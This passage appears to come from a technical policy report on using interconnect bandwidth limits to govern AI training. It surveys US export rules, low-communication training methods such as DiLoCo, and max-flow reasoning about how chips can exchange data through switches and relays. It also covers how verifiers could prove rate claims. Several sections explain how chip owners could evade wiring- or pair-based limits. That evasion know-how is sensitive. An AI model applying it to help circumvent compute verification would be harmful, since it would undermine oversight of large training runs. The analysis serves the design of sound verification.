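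The A800 and H800 therefore escaped the rule more because of how it combined its two conditions than because it measured port capacity. DeepSeek's experience points to a narrower problem with port capacity. A port total adds the connections inside a server to the network between servers, and a manufacturer can reduce the first without changing the second.

### Bandwidth in US law since 2025

The government returned to restricting chips by bandwidth within 18 months. On April 9, 2025, it told NVIDIA that exporting the H20 to China now required a license, as did exporting any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.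 The 2022 rule had applied only to chips that met both an interconnect bandwidth threshold and a processing performance threshold, but the new requirement had no performance condition, and either kind of bandwidth could trigger it. The government imposed it by letter rather than through a published regulation, and told NVIDIA a few days later that it would last indefinitely. By August 2025, NVIDIA reported that some Chinese customers had received licenses.

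Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory, has become more prominent in the rules as chip-to-chip bandwidth has become less so. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. The H20 can read its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100 can.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal if a chip's processing performance is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s. The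 exporter must also meet other conditions, such as keeping shipments to China to no more than half of what the maker ships to American customers.

The H200 has the same processing performance and full 900 GB/s of NVLink as the H100. Its ports carry 70% more than the 2022 limit, but an exporter in 2026 is more likely to get a license for it than an exporter in late 2023 was to get one for an H800. The Rubin's score of 140,000 is still more than six times the new ceiling.

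The 2026 rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but it requires the applicant to disclose it. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the figure before export, together with the chip's performance and memory figures. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. Officials can consider the bandwidth when they decide on an application.

The less restrictive entry from 2022, which has a 150 GB/s threshold, is the main rule on port bandwidth left on the control list. The bureau kept it in 2023, and the January 2026 rule changed how officials review licenses but not the list itself. The older limit of 2.0 GB/s per link on equipment that connects computers is a separate control. The published thresholds for AI chips sold to China don't limit chip-to-chip bandwidth, so the H20 letter is the only known requirement that depends on it.

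The United States also restricts exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, but the 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer does not include bandwidth. It covers systems that can perform at least 100 × 10¹⁵ 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 equipment racks. If an owner split such a machine evenly between two buildings a kilometer apart, it would appear to fall outside the definition, however fast the fiber between them.

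## How fast must chips exchange data to train together?

A capability rule must set the data rate above which two groups of chips count as connected. Whoever sets that threshold has to start from how fast training sends data between chips, which depends on how the developer divides the work. For one well-documented model, published estimates of this rate range from 0.013 to 131 GB/s, a factor of ten thousand.

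### What each way of dividing the work sends

Developers of large models usually combine three methods.

*Tensor parallelism*, the method that DeepSeek avoided when training on H800s, splits each layer among several chips, which must combine their results before any of them can continue. In the standard design, they do this twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 126 layers, so each pair of passes requires about 500 exchanges, one after another. At the 3.33-microsecond delay that DeepSeek reported for NVLink, the total delay is less than 2 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds, a realistic delay between distant data centers, it would be about 5 seconds, however high the bandwidth. Tensor parallelism also moves a lot of data, so developers normally keep it inside a server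 or a rack.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. Each group passes its activations to the next, and the gradients for those activations come back the other way. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token are 16,384 two-byte numbers, or about 33 kilobytes (KB), and the total grows with the number of tokens the model processes. This traffic crosses only the boundaries between groups, and a group can work on other text while it waits, so delay does less harm than in tensor parallelism.

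In *data parallelism*, where every group has its own full copy of the model, each group sends out its gradients at the end of a step and receives the average over all groups. The size of this exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much text the group has processed. Because the exchange is enormous but happens only once per step, low bandwidth slows training, while a delay of a few milliseconds makes almost no difference.

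### Gradients against text

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use these facts to propose a limit. They would divide chips into pods and make the connections between pods very slow. A pod could still run a finished model for users, because only text has to cross its boundary, but it would exchange gradients too slowly to train with other pods.

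They work out the required bandwidth for Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 H100s, the number of GPUs Meta used for each copy of the model during most of its training. The model has 405 billion gradients of two bytes each, or about 812 GB by their count. A pod has to send and receive that much in every step, which took about 6.2 seconds. For the exchange to keep up with the calculation, the pod needs 812/6.2, or 131 GB/s, in each direction.

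For inference (running a finished model), they count tokens. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one. In Meta's tests, 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. At the same rate per chip, 128 GPUs could read 40,000 per second, which takes 85 KB/s. Writing text is slower and takes about 17 KB/s. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of inference.

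Scher and Thiergart chose assumptions that make this gap look small. They suppose that a central server averages the gradients, so each pod sends them once and receives them once. Many clusters instead pass gradients around a ring, where each group sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients and n is the number of groups. With 128 pods, each pod would send nearly twice as much as it would with a central server. For inference, Scher and Thiergart ignore compression, although they think it could reduce a token to less than one bit.

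The 131 GB/s is for a whole pod of 128 chips, which is about 1 GB/s per chip, or a fiftieth of what a 400 Gb/s network card carries. A rule that allowed every chip 1 GB/s to the outside would therefore let these pods train together in the ordinary way, even though that limit is far below the H100's 450 GB/s of NVLink. A capability limit has to specify the size of the group as well as the rate.

### Training with rare synchronization

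Data parallelism doesn't have to synchronize at every step. The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All groups start with the same parameters, θ. Each group trains its own copy for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. H is typically between 30 and 500. The copies drift apart during this time, and group m ends up with parameters θₘ. It then calculates its total change:

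Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The groups average their changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to the parameters they all started from:

θ′ = OuterOpt(θ, (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M)/M)

Here M is the number of groups and θ′ is the new shared model, from which every group starts the next round. The outer optimizer treats the average change as if it were a gradient. It also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' movement and gives a much better model than plain averaging.

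Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism but happens only once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. Peak traffic stays the same because the groups still send everything at once and wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) lowers the peak by sending a few layers at a time on a fixed schedule. The groups also keep training while the data is in transit, and each number they send is rounded to four bits.

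The researchers compared this streaming method with data parallelism on a model with 1 billion parameters, using two groups and 100 local steps. After 250 billion tokens, both runs had the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, and the streaming method exchanged 11 terabytes. The streaming method scored slightly higher on two benchmarks and about two points lower on a third. With unlimited bandwidth, either run would take 6.75 hours. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second (0.125 GB/s), the researchers calculated that the streaming method would take 8.75 hours and data parallelism would take 1,097 hours.

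The method also tolerates longer delays. In a smaller test, the loss rose by less than 0.2% when updates arrived as many as ten steps late, and in a large model ten steps can last more than a minute. In the definition of effective capability, the tolerable delay is therefore microseconds for tensor parallelism and seconds or more for this method. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when late updates were used without the layer-by-layer schedule, training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters broke down after 500 steps with one group of settings and after 900 with another.

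### Results at larger scale

Infrequent synchronization does less harm to larger models and more harm when the chips are split into more groups. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, with groups synchronizing every 30 steps. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9% higher than under data parallelism for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, it was 0.19% lower with two groups and 0.29% higher with four. Larger models also tolerated longer gaps between exchanges.

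Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer makes the groups wait for each other. A central program on ordinary CPUs merges the updates that have arrived and sends out the result, and a group that falls behind rejoins later. Earlier methods already tolerated missing groups to some extent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a survey of the governance problems, notes that training still works when only some groups can take part in a round of averaging.

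*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a test with eight groups and a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. Results were also close at 9 billion parameters, the largest size in the comparison. Simply rounding the exchanged numbers to four bits raised the loss by 0.09% in a smaller model, but rounding to two bits raised it by 32%.

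*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) had pointed out that researchers mostly compared losses and rarely checked how models performed after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one. Google's team did check, and its Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that the tests are noisy at this scale, and they show no sign of a general loss of ability.

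Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, or 0.25 to 0.6 GB/s, and training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because the conventional run had no reserved bandwidth, which a company would arrange for a serious project. More usefully, the scattered groups of chips trained about as fast as groups in a single data center.

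The largest model in these experiments is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it over the internet with participants they had not vetted. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join, and each round combined updates from up to 20 participants. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update. It stored the rest locally and added them to later updates.

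Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say download speeds were at most 500 megabits per second and upload speeds at most 110. The 70-second average is hard to reconcile with those limits, because an update is about 2 GB at the stated compression, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU and not to each participant. Even with a ten-minute download and a slow upload, the chips would have been computing about 60% of the time.

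The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 and 84.3 on the same tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Still, the run shows that a 72-billion-parameter model can learn well with rare, heavily compressed synchronization.

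The run was still small by regulatory standards. It took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is roughly a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order. It also used at most 20 groups per round, whereas Meta's 16,384 GPUs would form 128 groups if divided into pods of 128. Charles and colleagues' results suggest that using so many groups would reduce model quality, but less so for a very large model. No one has publicly reported measuring either effect at that scale.

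### From an estimate to a limit

Scher and Thiergart wrote before most of these results, but they allowed for progress. They assume that an owner trying to evade the limit can synchronize 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold. The pod then has to send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. This is above the 85 KB/s needed for inference and about a hundredth of what the low-communication training run needs. Under this limit, a two-month run would take about 17 years.

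Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction in the data each participant sends, more than any of the large experiments achieved. Lidin and colleagues describe their compression as more than 146-fold, but that figure is right only if the starting point is 32-bit numbers. Scher and Thiergart start from 16 bits, which makes the equivalent about 73-fold. Combined with 30 local steps, this reduces the data sent by a factor of about 2,200. Applied to Llama 3.1 405B, Covenant's method would have each pod send about 60 MB/s, and a limit of 1 megabit per second would slow it by a factor of nearly 500.

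Charles and colleagues simulated the same Llama model, and their estimates can be set beside Scher and Thiergart's:

| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Assumptions | Rate in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Scher and Thiergart | 6.2-second steps, no waiting | 131 GB/s |
| Ordinary training, Charles and colleagues | 26-second steps, chips idle half the time | 15.8 GB/s |
| Rare synchronization, Charles and colleagues | 100 local steps, chips idle half the time | 0.25 GB/s |
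| Rare synchronization, Scher and Thiergart | 100 local steps, 100-fold compression | 0.0131 GB/s |
| Proposed limit | | 0.000125 GB/s |
| Inference | Reading text on 128 GPUs | 0.000085 GB/s |

The two estimates for ordinary training differ by a factor of eight, although both use the same model and gradient size. Charles and colleagues assume a step about four times as long, and they let the chips spend half their time waiting, which doubles the time available for each exchange. These two assumptions, neither of which is a fact about the chips or their connections, explain almost the whole difference. A regulator who defines two groups of chips as connected if they "can train together" therefore also has to specify how efficiently they must be able to train.

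Scher and Thiergart call their limit an illustration and list several weaknesses. They extrapolated the inference figure from 16 GPUs to 128, although larger pods may process more text per chip. They based their compression factor on a result from fine-tuning, not training from scratch, and simply multiplied that factor by the saving from local steps. They had no access to companies' private methods. Images, sound and video could exceed a limit designed for text, so pods that handle them might need extra supervision.

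The limit would also make loading a model very slow. Copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest equipment that periodically switches to full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Owners could try to synchronize during these full-speed periods, but at 6.2 seconds per step they would have to train for about 28,000 steps in between. The experiments on infrequent synchronization that Scher and Thiergart cite go up to 500 steps.

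Pipeline parallelism narrows the gap in communication between training and inference. In each direction, the activations for one Llama token take about 15,000 times as many bits as the token itself, compared with 1.5 million times as many for gradients. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious ratio for activations of 1,000 or more. They test their limit on an owner who claims to be running 128 separate models but has spread the layers of one huge model across 128 pods. If the activations for a token are only 5,000 numbers, 125 KB/s is enough for 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, the owner could process only 1,250 tokens per second, about a two-thousandth of the rate at which Meta trained Llama. They add that future models might pass on much sparser activations, which would weaken the limit.

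### Why the number moves

Researchers tested a limit on real hardware in 2026, but even a limit that works as designed can be set at the wrong rate, and the right rate changes with the models. As models get larger, computing time grows faster than the amount of data to exchange, so the groups have longer to send each update. Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth chips would need to spend 95% of their time computing. Between models of 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, it rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second for data parallelism but stayed between 1 and 5 for their own method.

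Pods that take longer over each training step need less bandwidth. In simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo with a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers, one-second steps required 0.84 gigabits per second and five-second steps required 0.17. A pod with fewer or older chips takes longer over each step, so it can use a slower connection. A regulator who reduces the allowed pod size as a precaution would therefore have to lower the bandwidth limit too.

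An owner can also accept a longer run. A limit of 1 megabit per second lets a pod send about 11 GB a day, or 4 terabytes a year. The model and the training method determine how much data a run must exchange in total, so an owner who can wait twice as long needs only half the bandwidth. The limit prevents a large run only if the run would take too long to be worthwhile, perhaps because the model would be obsolete by the end. Better algorithms make waiting easier because they reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that low bandwidth makes large training runs more expensive but still possible.

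Reinforcement learning also weakens the limit. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing can go into producing the attempts, which is inference. A pod that only produces attempts sends out text, at rates that a limit designed to allow inference has to permit. It also needs the latest parameters from time to time. At 1 megabit per second, an update to Llama 3.1 405B would take 18 hours to arrive even with 100-fold compression. The pod could contribute just as much computing in the meantime, but it would be using an older version of the model.

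Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem with synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. If generating this text takes most of the computing, they say, a limit on connections may not slow training much. An inspector who saw only the rate of traffic could not tell a pod generating synthetic data from one answering customers' questions.

These changes have already made the 100-gigabit-per-second network threshold in the 2023 US executive order out of date. In Charles and colleagues' simulation, ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B across data centers needs 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time, so the threshold was about right for that method. With 100 local steps between synchronizations, the same training needs only 2 gigabits per second.

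A regulator can respond by lowering the limit, but only to the rate that inference requires. Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit is already within a factor of 1.5 of that minimum, and faster chips will raise the minimum by processing more text per second. Compressing text to one bit per token would lower the rate that Scher and Thiergart's pod needs from 85 KB/s to 5 KB/s. They expect some gap between the data rates for gradients and text to remain as distributed training advances, though the limit would have to change over time.

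## Is another route at the same speed the same link?

A rule that sets a data rate must also state whether the route matters. Two chips with no cable between them may exchange data as fast as if they had one. This is normal in the largest AI machines, because few or none of their chips are wired directly to each other.

### Machines with few direct links

In NVIDIA's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, data goes from one GPU to a switch and from there to another GPU, at full NVLink speed and with the same delay for every pair. No wire runs directly between two GPUs. NVIDIA describes a spine of 5,000 cables and trays of switches, with four switch chips in each tray. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports nine trays per rack, which makes 36 switch chips. Each GPU has up to 36 NVLink links, presumably one to each switch chip.

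A rule on direct GPU-to-GPU links would, if read literally, cover none of the rack's 2,556 pairs of GPUs, because the links run through switch chips. But NVIDIA calls NVLink a "direct GPU-to-GPU interconnect" on its product page, one sentence before explaining the role of the switch chips. A regulator could therefore use "direct" in NVIDIA's sense while an owner takes it literally.

Google arranges its chips differently. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the documentation for the company's seventh-generation TPU, describes a three-dimensional grid in which each chip is linked only to its nearest neighbors. The grid is a torus, so the two ends of every row join up and each chip has six neighbors. Each link carries 100 GB/s in one direction. Data for any other chip has to pass through the chips in between. The largest Ironwood machine has 9,216 chips, which form about 42 million pairs, and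 only one pair in 1,500 is directly linked.

The links in a single network can take several forms. For one rack of 64 Ironwood chips, Google (2025) lists 96 optical fibers, 80 copper cables and 64 traces, the metal lines on a circuit board. A rule that named only copper cables would cover a third of these links. The fibers lead out of the rack to optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another without reading the data. If a rule defines a link as a connection that passes through no switch, its drafter has to decide whether these devices count as switches.

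A wiring rule can also separate machines that perform alike. In *ForestColl*, Zhao, Maleki and colleagues (2024) compare NVIDIA's A100 server with a server of AMD MI250 GPUs. Each GPU can send 300 GB/s to the others in the A100 server and 350 GB/s in the AMD server. The A100s communicate through switches and the MI250s over direct wires, so a rule that counted only direct wires as links would cover only the AMD server.

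The choice of network protocol may matter just as little. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on one cluster with Ethernet and another with InfiniBand, both at 50 GB/s per GPU. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tuned the two clusters until they performed equivalently on large training runs. The 2006 export rule treated Ethernet and InfiniBand alike, but it treated a proprietary network of the same speed differently.

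### Flow and cut

Suppose chips A and B share a 100 GB/s link, and data can also travel from A to B through two relays, C and D, at 50 GB/s each. If A uses all three routes at once, it can send B 200 GB/s, which is the maximum flow from A to B.

No cleverer routing could do better. Draw a line around A, and everything A sends to B has to cross it. The connections that cross the line carry 100, 50 and 50 GB/s, or 200 in total. Mathematicians call a set of connections like this a cut, because removing all of them would separate A from B. The flow can't exceed the capacity of any cut, so the smallest one sets a ceiling. In the 1950s, Ford and Fulkerson proved that some routing always reaches it:

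maximum flow from A to B = capacity of the smallest cut between A and B

Now the owner removes the link, and the smallest cut falls to 100 GB/s. An inspector could confirm that the link was gone, but A and B could still exchange data at 100 GB/s, the same speed the link had provided.

Adding up the speeds of the paths can give too high a total when the paths share a part. If C and D both send their data on through one switch that can forward only 60 GB/s, the smallest cut runs through that switch. Without the link, A could then send B only 60 GB/s, although the speeds of the two paths add up to 100 GB/s.

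Schrijver's *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* traces this mathematics to a 1955 report for the US Air Force that stayed secret until 1999. In it, Harris and Ross looked for the smallest set of connections whose loss would stop rail traffic from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. Their model had 44 railway districts and 105 connections. They found a way to move 163,000 tons and a cut with the same capacity, so no plan could move more and no cut could have less capacity. They also criticized specialists who treated a railway as a collection of separate through lines. Even if all those lines are out of action, they warned, "alternative routings" may still carry the traffic. A rule that lists forbidden cables can likewise miss traffic that takes another route.

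Engineers who plan traffic between GPUs already treat a switch and a set of direct wires as interchangeable. *MCCL* (2026), which presents software for planning this traffic, replaces each server's switch in its model with imaginary links between every pair of GPUs connected by a path. It then limits the traffic across every cut, or division of the network into two parts, so that the imaginary links can't carry more than the real machine can. Zhao and colleagues make a similar substitution and prove that it doesn't reduce performance in the operations they study.

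In those collective operations, all the GPUs exchange data at once, and their speed depends heavily on software. On two servers with eight A100s each, Zhao and colleagues ran the operations 27% to 130% faster than NVIDIA's library did. On four AMD servers, their schedules were on average almost four times as fast as AMD's library. The cables were the same in each comparison. The cut gives the maximum rate the hardware allows, and a rate measured with the manufacturer's software may be far below it. A regulator who wants to know how fast two groups of chips *could* exchange data therefore needs to know the cut, which is harder to establish than an observed rate.

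A relay can even outperform a direct wire. NVIDIA builds arithmetic units into its NVLink switches, so a switch can add up the gradients from many GPUs and send back only the total. Each GPU then sends its gradients once, whereas it would send nearly twice as much if the GPUs passed them around a ring. The chips therefore finish sooner at the same bandwidth.

### What a chip's ports allow

The line around A also explains the connection between port capacity and effective capability. Whatever route the data takes, it leaves A through A's ports and enters B through B's ports. Therefore

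rate from A to B ≤ the smaller of (what A's ports can send, what B's ports can receive)

This port bound holds for any number of cables, switches and relays. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink and 64 GB/s over PCIe, so no arrangement of the equipment around it will let it send more than 514 GB/s.

The bound can be much higher than the speed of any single link. Two neighboring Ironwood chips share a link of 100 GB/s, but each chip has six such links and can send 600 GB/s in total. A torus contains six separate routes between any two chips. If the other chips had no traffic of their own and the software used every route, the two neighbors could exchange 600 GB/s. Without the link between them, they could still exchange 500 GB/s. The chips also have an ordinary data-center network, but at 12.5 GB/s per chip it adds little.

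A group of chips likewise can't send data faster than all its members' ports combined. But this limit may be far too high, because most of the ports connect to other chips in the group. The table compares the limit with the actual bandwidth between two equal groups, in GB/s in one direction.

| Machine | Each group | All ports in one group | Cut between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin rack, NVLink only | 36 GPUs | 64,800 | 64,800 |
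| Ironwood, 8 × 8 × 16 torus | 512 chips | 307,200 | 12,800 |
| Two pods of H100s, 1 GB/s outside connection per chip | 128 GPUs | 65,792 | 128 |

In the Rubin rack, the two figures are equal because the switches can carry all the GPUs' traffic at full speed. Both are based on the higher of NVIDIA's two published NVLink rates for the Rubin, 1,800 GB/s per GPU in one direction. At the lower rate of 1,500 GB/s, both would be 54,000 GB/s. Dividing the torus in half across its long dimension cuts 128 links, 64 in the middle and 64 where the ends join. Those links carry 12,800 GB/s, or 25 GB/s per chip, a twenty-fourth of what the chips' ports could send. If every chip sent data evenly to all the others, half the data would cross that boundary, so no chip could average more than 50 GB/s.

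A port rule can therefore overestimate how quickly chips can exchange data, but not underestimate it. Chips with slow ports can't exchange data quickly by any route, and whether chips with fast ports can depends on what the owner has built around them. A regulator can get a much tighter bound by counting only the ports that lead out of a pod, but this requires knowing which ports those are, which depends on the installation rather than the chip.

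### Pairs and groups

The pods in the last row of the table show why a rule on training shouldn't measure bandwidth one pair of chips at a time. Each of the 128 chips in one pod has a single 1 GB/s connection to its own counterpart in the other. No chip has a fast connection outside its pod, but the two pods can exchange 128 GB/s in total.

That is almost the 131 GB/s per pod that Scher and Thiergart calculated for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip sent an equal share of the gradients, 6.3 GB per step, the two pods could train as one machine with hardly any waiting, even under a rule that limited each chip to sending 2 GB/s to the outside.

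Counting relays doesn't make the pair a better unit. Suppose one chip has a large amount of data to send to a chip in the other pod. It can split the data among all 128 chips in its pod over their fast internal connections, each chip can send its part across, and the receiving pod can collect the parts. That pair of chips can then exchange 128 GB/s. Any of the 16,384 pairs with one chip in each pod can do the same, but not all at once, so adding up their rates would give a false total of about two million GB/s. The cut between the pods gives the correct total of 128 GB/s.

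Harris and Ross faced the same choice of unit. They first considered making every railway junction a point in their network, then chose whole districts and estimated the total capacity between neighboring ones. For AI chips, the equivalent is to treat a pod as one point and measure everything that crosses its boundary.

Zhao and colleagues give a formula that works for any group. In one common operation, every chip starts with a share of the data and all of them need a copy of the whole. If there are N chips and M bytes in total, each share is M/N bytes. For any group S that doesn't contain all the chips, at least one copy of each share in the group has to leave it, so

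time ≥ (M/N) × (number of chips in S) / (bandwidth out of S)

The group that gives the longest time is the bottleneck. For example, four A100 servers have eight GPUs each, and every GPU holds 1 GB and can exchange 25 GB/s with other servers. The 24 GB from three of the servers has to enter the fourth at 200 GB/s, which takes 0.12 seconds. The same calculation for a single GPU gives only 0.095 seconds, because it has to receive 31 GB and its connections inside and outside the server add up to 325 GB/s. This underestimates the time because the chip's own ports aren't the bottleneck here.

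Some proposed rules already refer to groups, though the wording can leave the group unclear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that names no type of link. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the draft, which treats chips as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if they are "networked to perform workloads together", or if the "sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts" (servers) is above 25 gigabits per second.

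Suppose four servers in different towns can each send and receive 10 gigabits per second. They form six pairs, and each pair can communicate at 10 gigabits per second, so the sum over pairs is 60. All four servers together can send only 40. If two of them train one copy of a model and the other two train another, the copies can exchange data at 20. The first two figures are above the limit and the last is below it. The phrase about performing workloads together might still cover the servers, but then the case would depend on that phrase rather than on the number.

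A limit on each pair of servers also lets each server send more in total as a cluster grows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, describe a procedure in which the verifier checks that traffic stays below a threshold "across all node pairs", where a node is a server. They propose 1 MB/s and tested it with two nodes, so the limit on the pair was also the limit on everything a node could send. With 101 nodes, a threshold applied separately to each pair would let every node send a total of 100 MB/s. Their procedure also requires the prover to account for all links between nodes, which would let a verifier check each node's total instead.

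### When a relay's delay matters

A relay that matches a wire's bandwidth still adds delay. How much depends partly on whether the relay waits for the whole message. A gigabyte takes 20 milliseconds to travel at 50 GB/s. If a relay stores all of it before passing it on, the trip takes 40 milliseconds. Network switches instead forward data in small pieces, so that the first pieces arrive while the sender is still sending the last. With k relays, the time is roughly

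L + S/B + k × (d + p/B)

where L is the delay without relays, S the size of the message, B the bandwidth, d the time a relay needs to handle a piece, and p the size of a piece. A piece of 4,000 bytes takes 0.08 microseconds to travel at 50 GB/s, so d usually matters more.

DeepSeek's measurements give a rough idea of the delay a relay adds. Sending a tiny message through several InfiniBand switches instead of one added 0.9 microseconds to a delay of 2.8. That is negligible when a chip sends its 6.3 GB share of Llama's gradients to be averaged. But a message of 50,000 bytes takes only 1 microsecond to transmit at 50 GB/s, so the extra switches would make the whole exchange about a quarter slower. The relay's delay therefore matters for methods that exchange small messages many times in a row, such as tensor parallelism.

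Google's designs follow this distinction. In a torus of 1,024 chips, data makes 16 hops from chip to chip to travel between the two most distant chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a new arrangement, for a chip meant to run finished models, that reduces this to seven hops and cuts delays by up to 50% in communication-heavy work. Such models often send each token to experts on distant chips and can't continue until the results come back. For its training chip of the same generation, Google kept the torus, which suits the traffic between neighboring chips when training models without separate experts. The company evidently considers relays through other chips good enough for its largest training runs.

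A regulator would gain little by adding delay, because delay barely affects large transfers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe to discourage owners from sending data between GPUs through the CPU. A gigabyte takes about 16 milliseconds over the H100's PCIe port, so an extra 100 microseconds would lengthen the transfer by less than 1%. The delay would have to be many times longer to hamper an exchange of gradients, and it would then disrupt almost everything else the server does.

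### A false claim about the wire, a true one about the rate

Suppose a switch connects chips A and B. It forwards 100 GB/s between them and adds less than a microsecond, and the training method can tolerate that delay. Whether the owner has told the truth depends on what the owner claimed:

| Owner's claim | With the switch in place |
|---|---|
| A cable runs directly from A to B | false |
| A and B can exchange at least 100 GB/s | true |
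| No cable runs directly from A to B | true |
| A and B can't exchange more than 10 GB/s | false |

When a switch matches a direct cable in bandwidth and delay, the truth of the owner's declaration depends on whether it described the wiring or the rate. An owner who declared a direct cable but installed the switch has misreported the machine, even though it performs as declared. If the owner declared only the rate, an inspector who finds the switch has found no violation. Under a ban, an owner who promised only to leave out the cable can install the switch without breaking the promise, but an owner who promised a low rate cannot.

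To match a cable, a switch must also have capacity available when the chips need it. A cable between A and B carries only their data, but other chips may use the switch too. If four pairs of chips share a switch that can forward 100 GB/s in total, each pair can reach 100 GB/s while the others are idle. When all four pairs send data at once, they average at most 25 GB/s each. A rule that counts the switch as equivalent to a cable therefore has to specify what other traffic is running when someone measures the rate.

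## What can be proved about a wire, and what about a rate?

An owner can make four claims about two chips, A and B: that a cable runs directly between them, that no cable does, that they can exchange at least X gigabytes per second (an *at-least claim*), or that they can exchange no more than X (an *at-most claim*).

A single example proves that a cable exists or that a rate is possible. To prove that a cable doesn't exist or that a rate is out of reach, an owner has to rule out every alternative, including ones the verifier hasn't thought of. For cables the alternatives are limited, because any cable between two devices has to start at a port on one of them. But data can travel between the devices through any equipment inside or outside the building.

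### Proving a minimum rate

The most direct evidence for an at-least claim is a transfer. The verifier sends A a random number, which tells A to send S bytes of data to B. Each chip then signs the verifier's number together with a digest of the data it sent or received. A digest is a short number that would change if any of the data did. If matching digests arrive T seconds after the verifier sent the random number, then

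rate from A to B ≥ S/T

T also includes the time for the verifier's messages and for computing the digests, so the chips may transfer data faster than the measured rate, but not slower. If the test moves 50 GB in 0.55 seconds, the rate was at least 91 GB/s. The data may have gone through a cable, a switch or another server, and the verifier doesn't need to know which.

The verifier needs to know that all 50 GB went from A to B during the test. An owner who knew the data in advance could copy it to B before the test. If A generated the data from the verifier's random number by a known formula, the owner could pass that number to B, which would generate the same data. A therefore has to generate the data from a secret random number of its own. The owner might also place a third chip next to A to receive the data, compute the digest and send only those few bytes to B for signing. A can prevent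 this by encrypting the data with a key shared only with B, provided that B's software never reveals the key.

The verifier therefore has to trust the keys and software of both chips, and whoever vouches for them, but not the owner or the cabling. The result holds only for the network traffic at the time. A test of two groups of chips requires every chip to send data at once.

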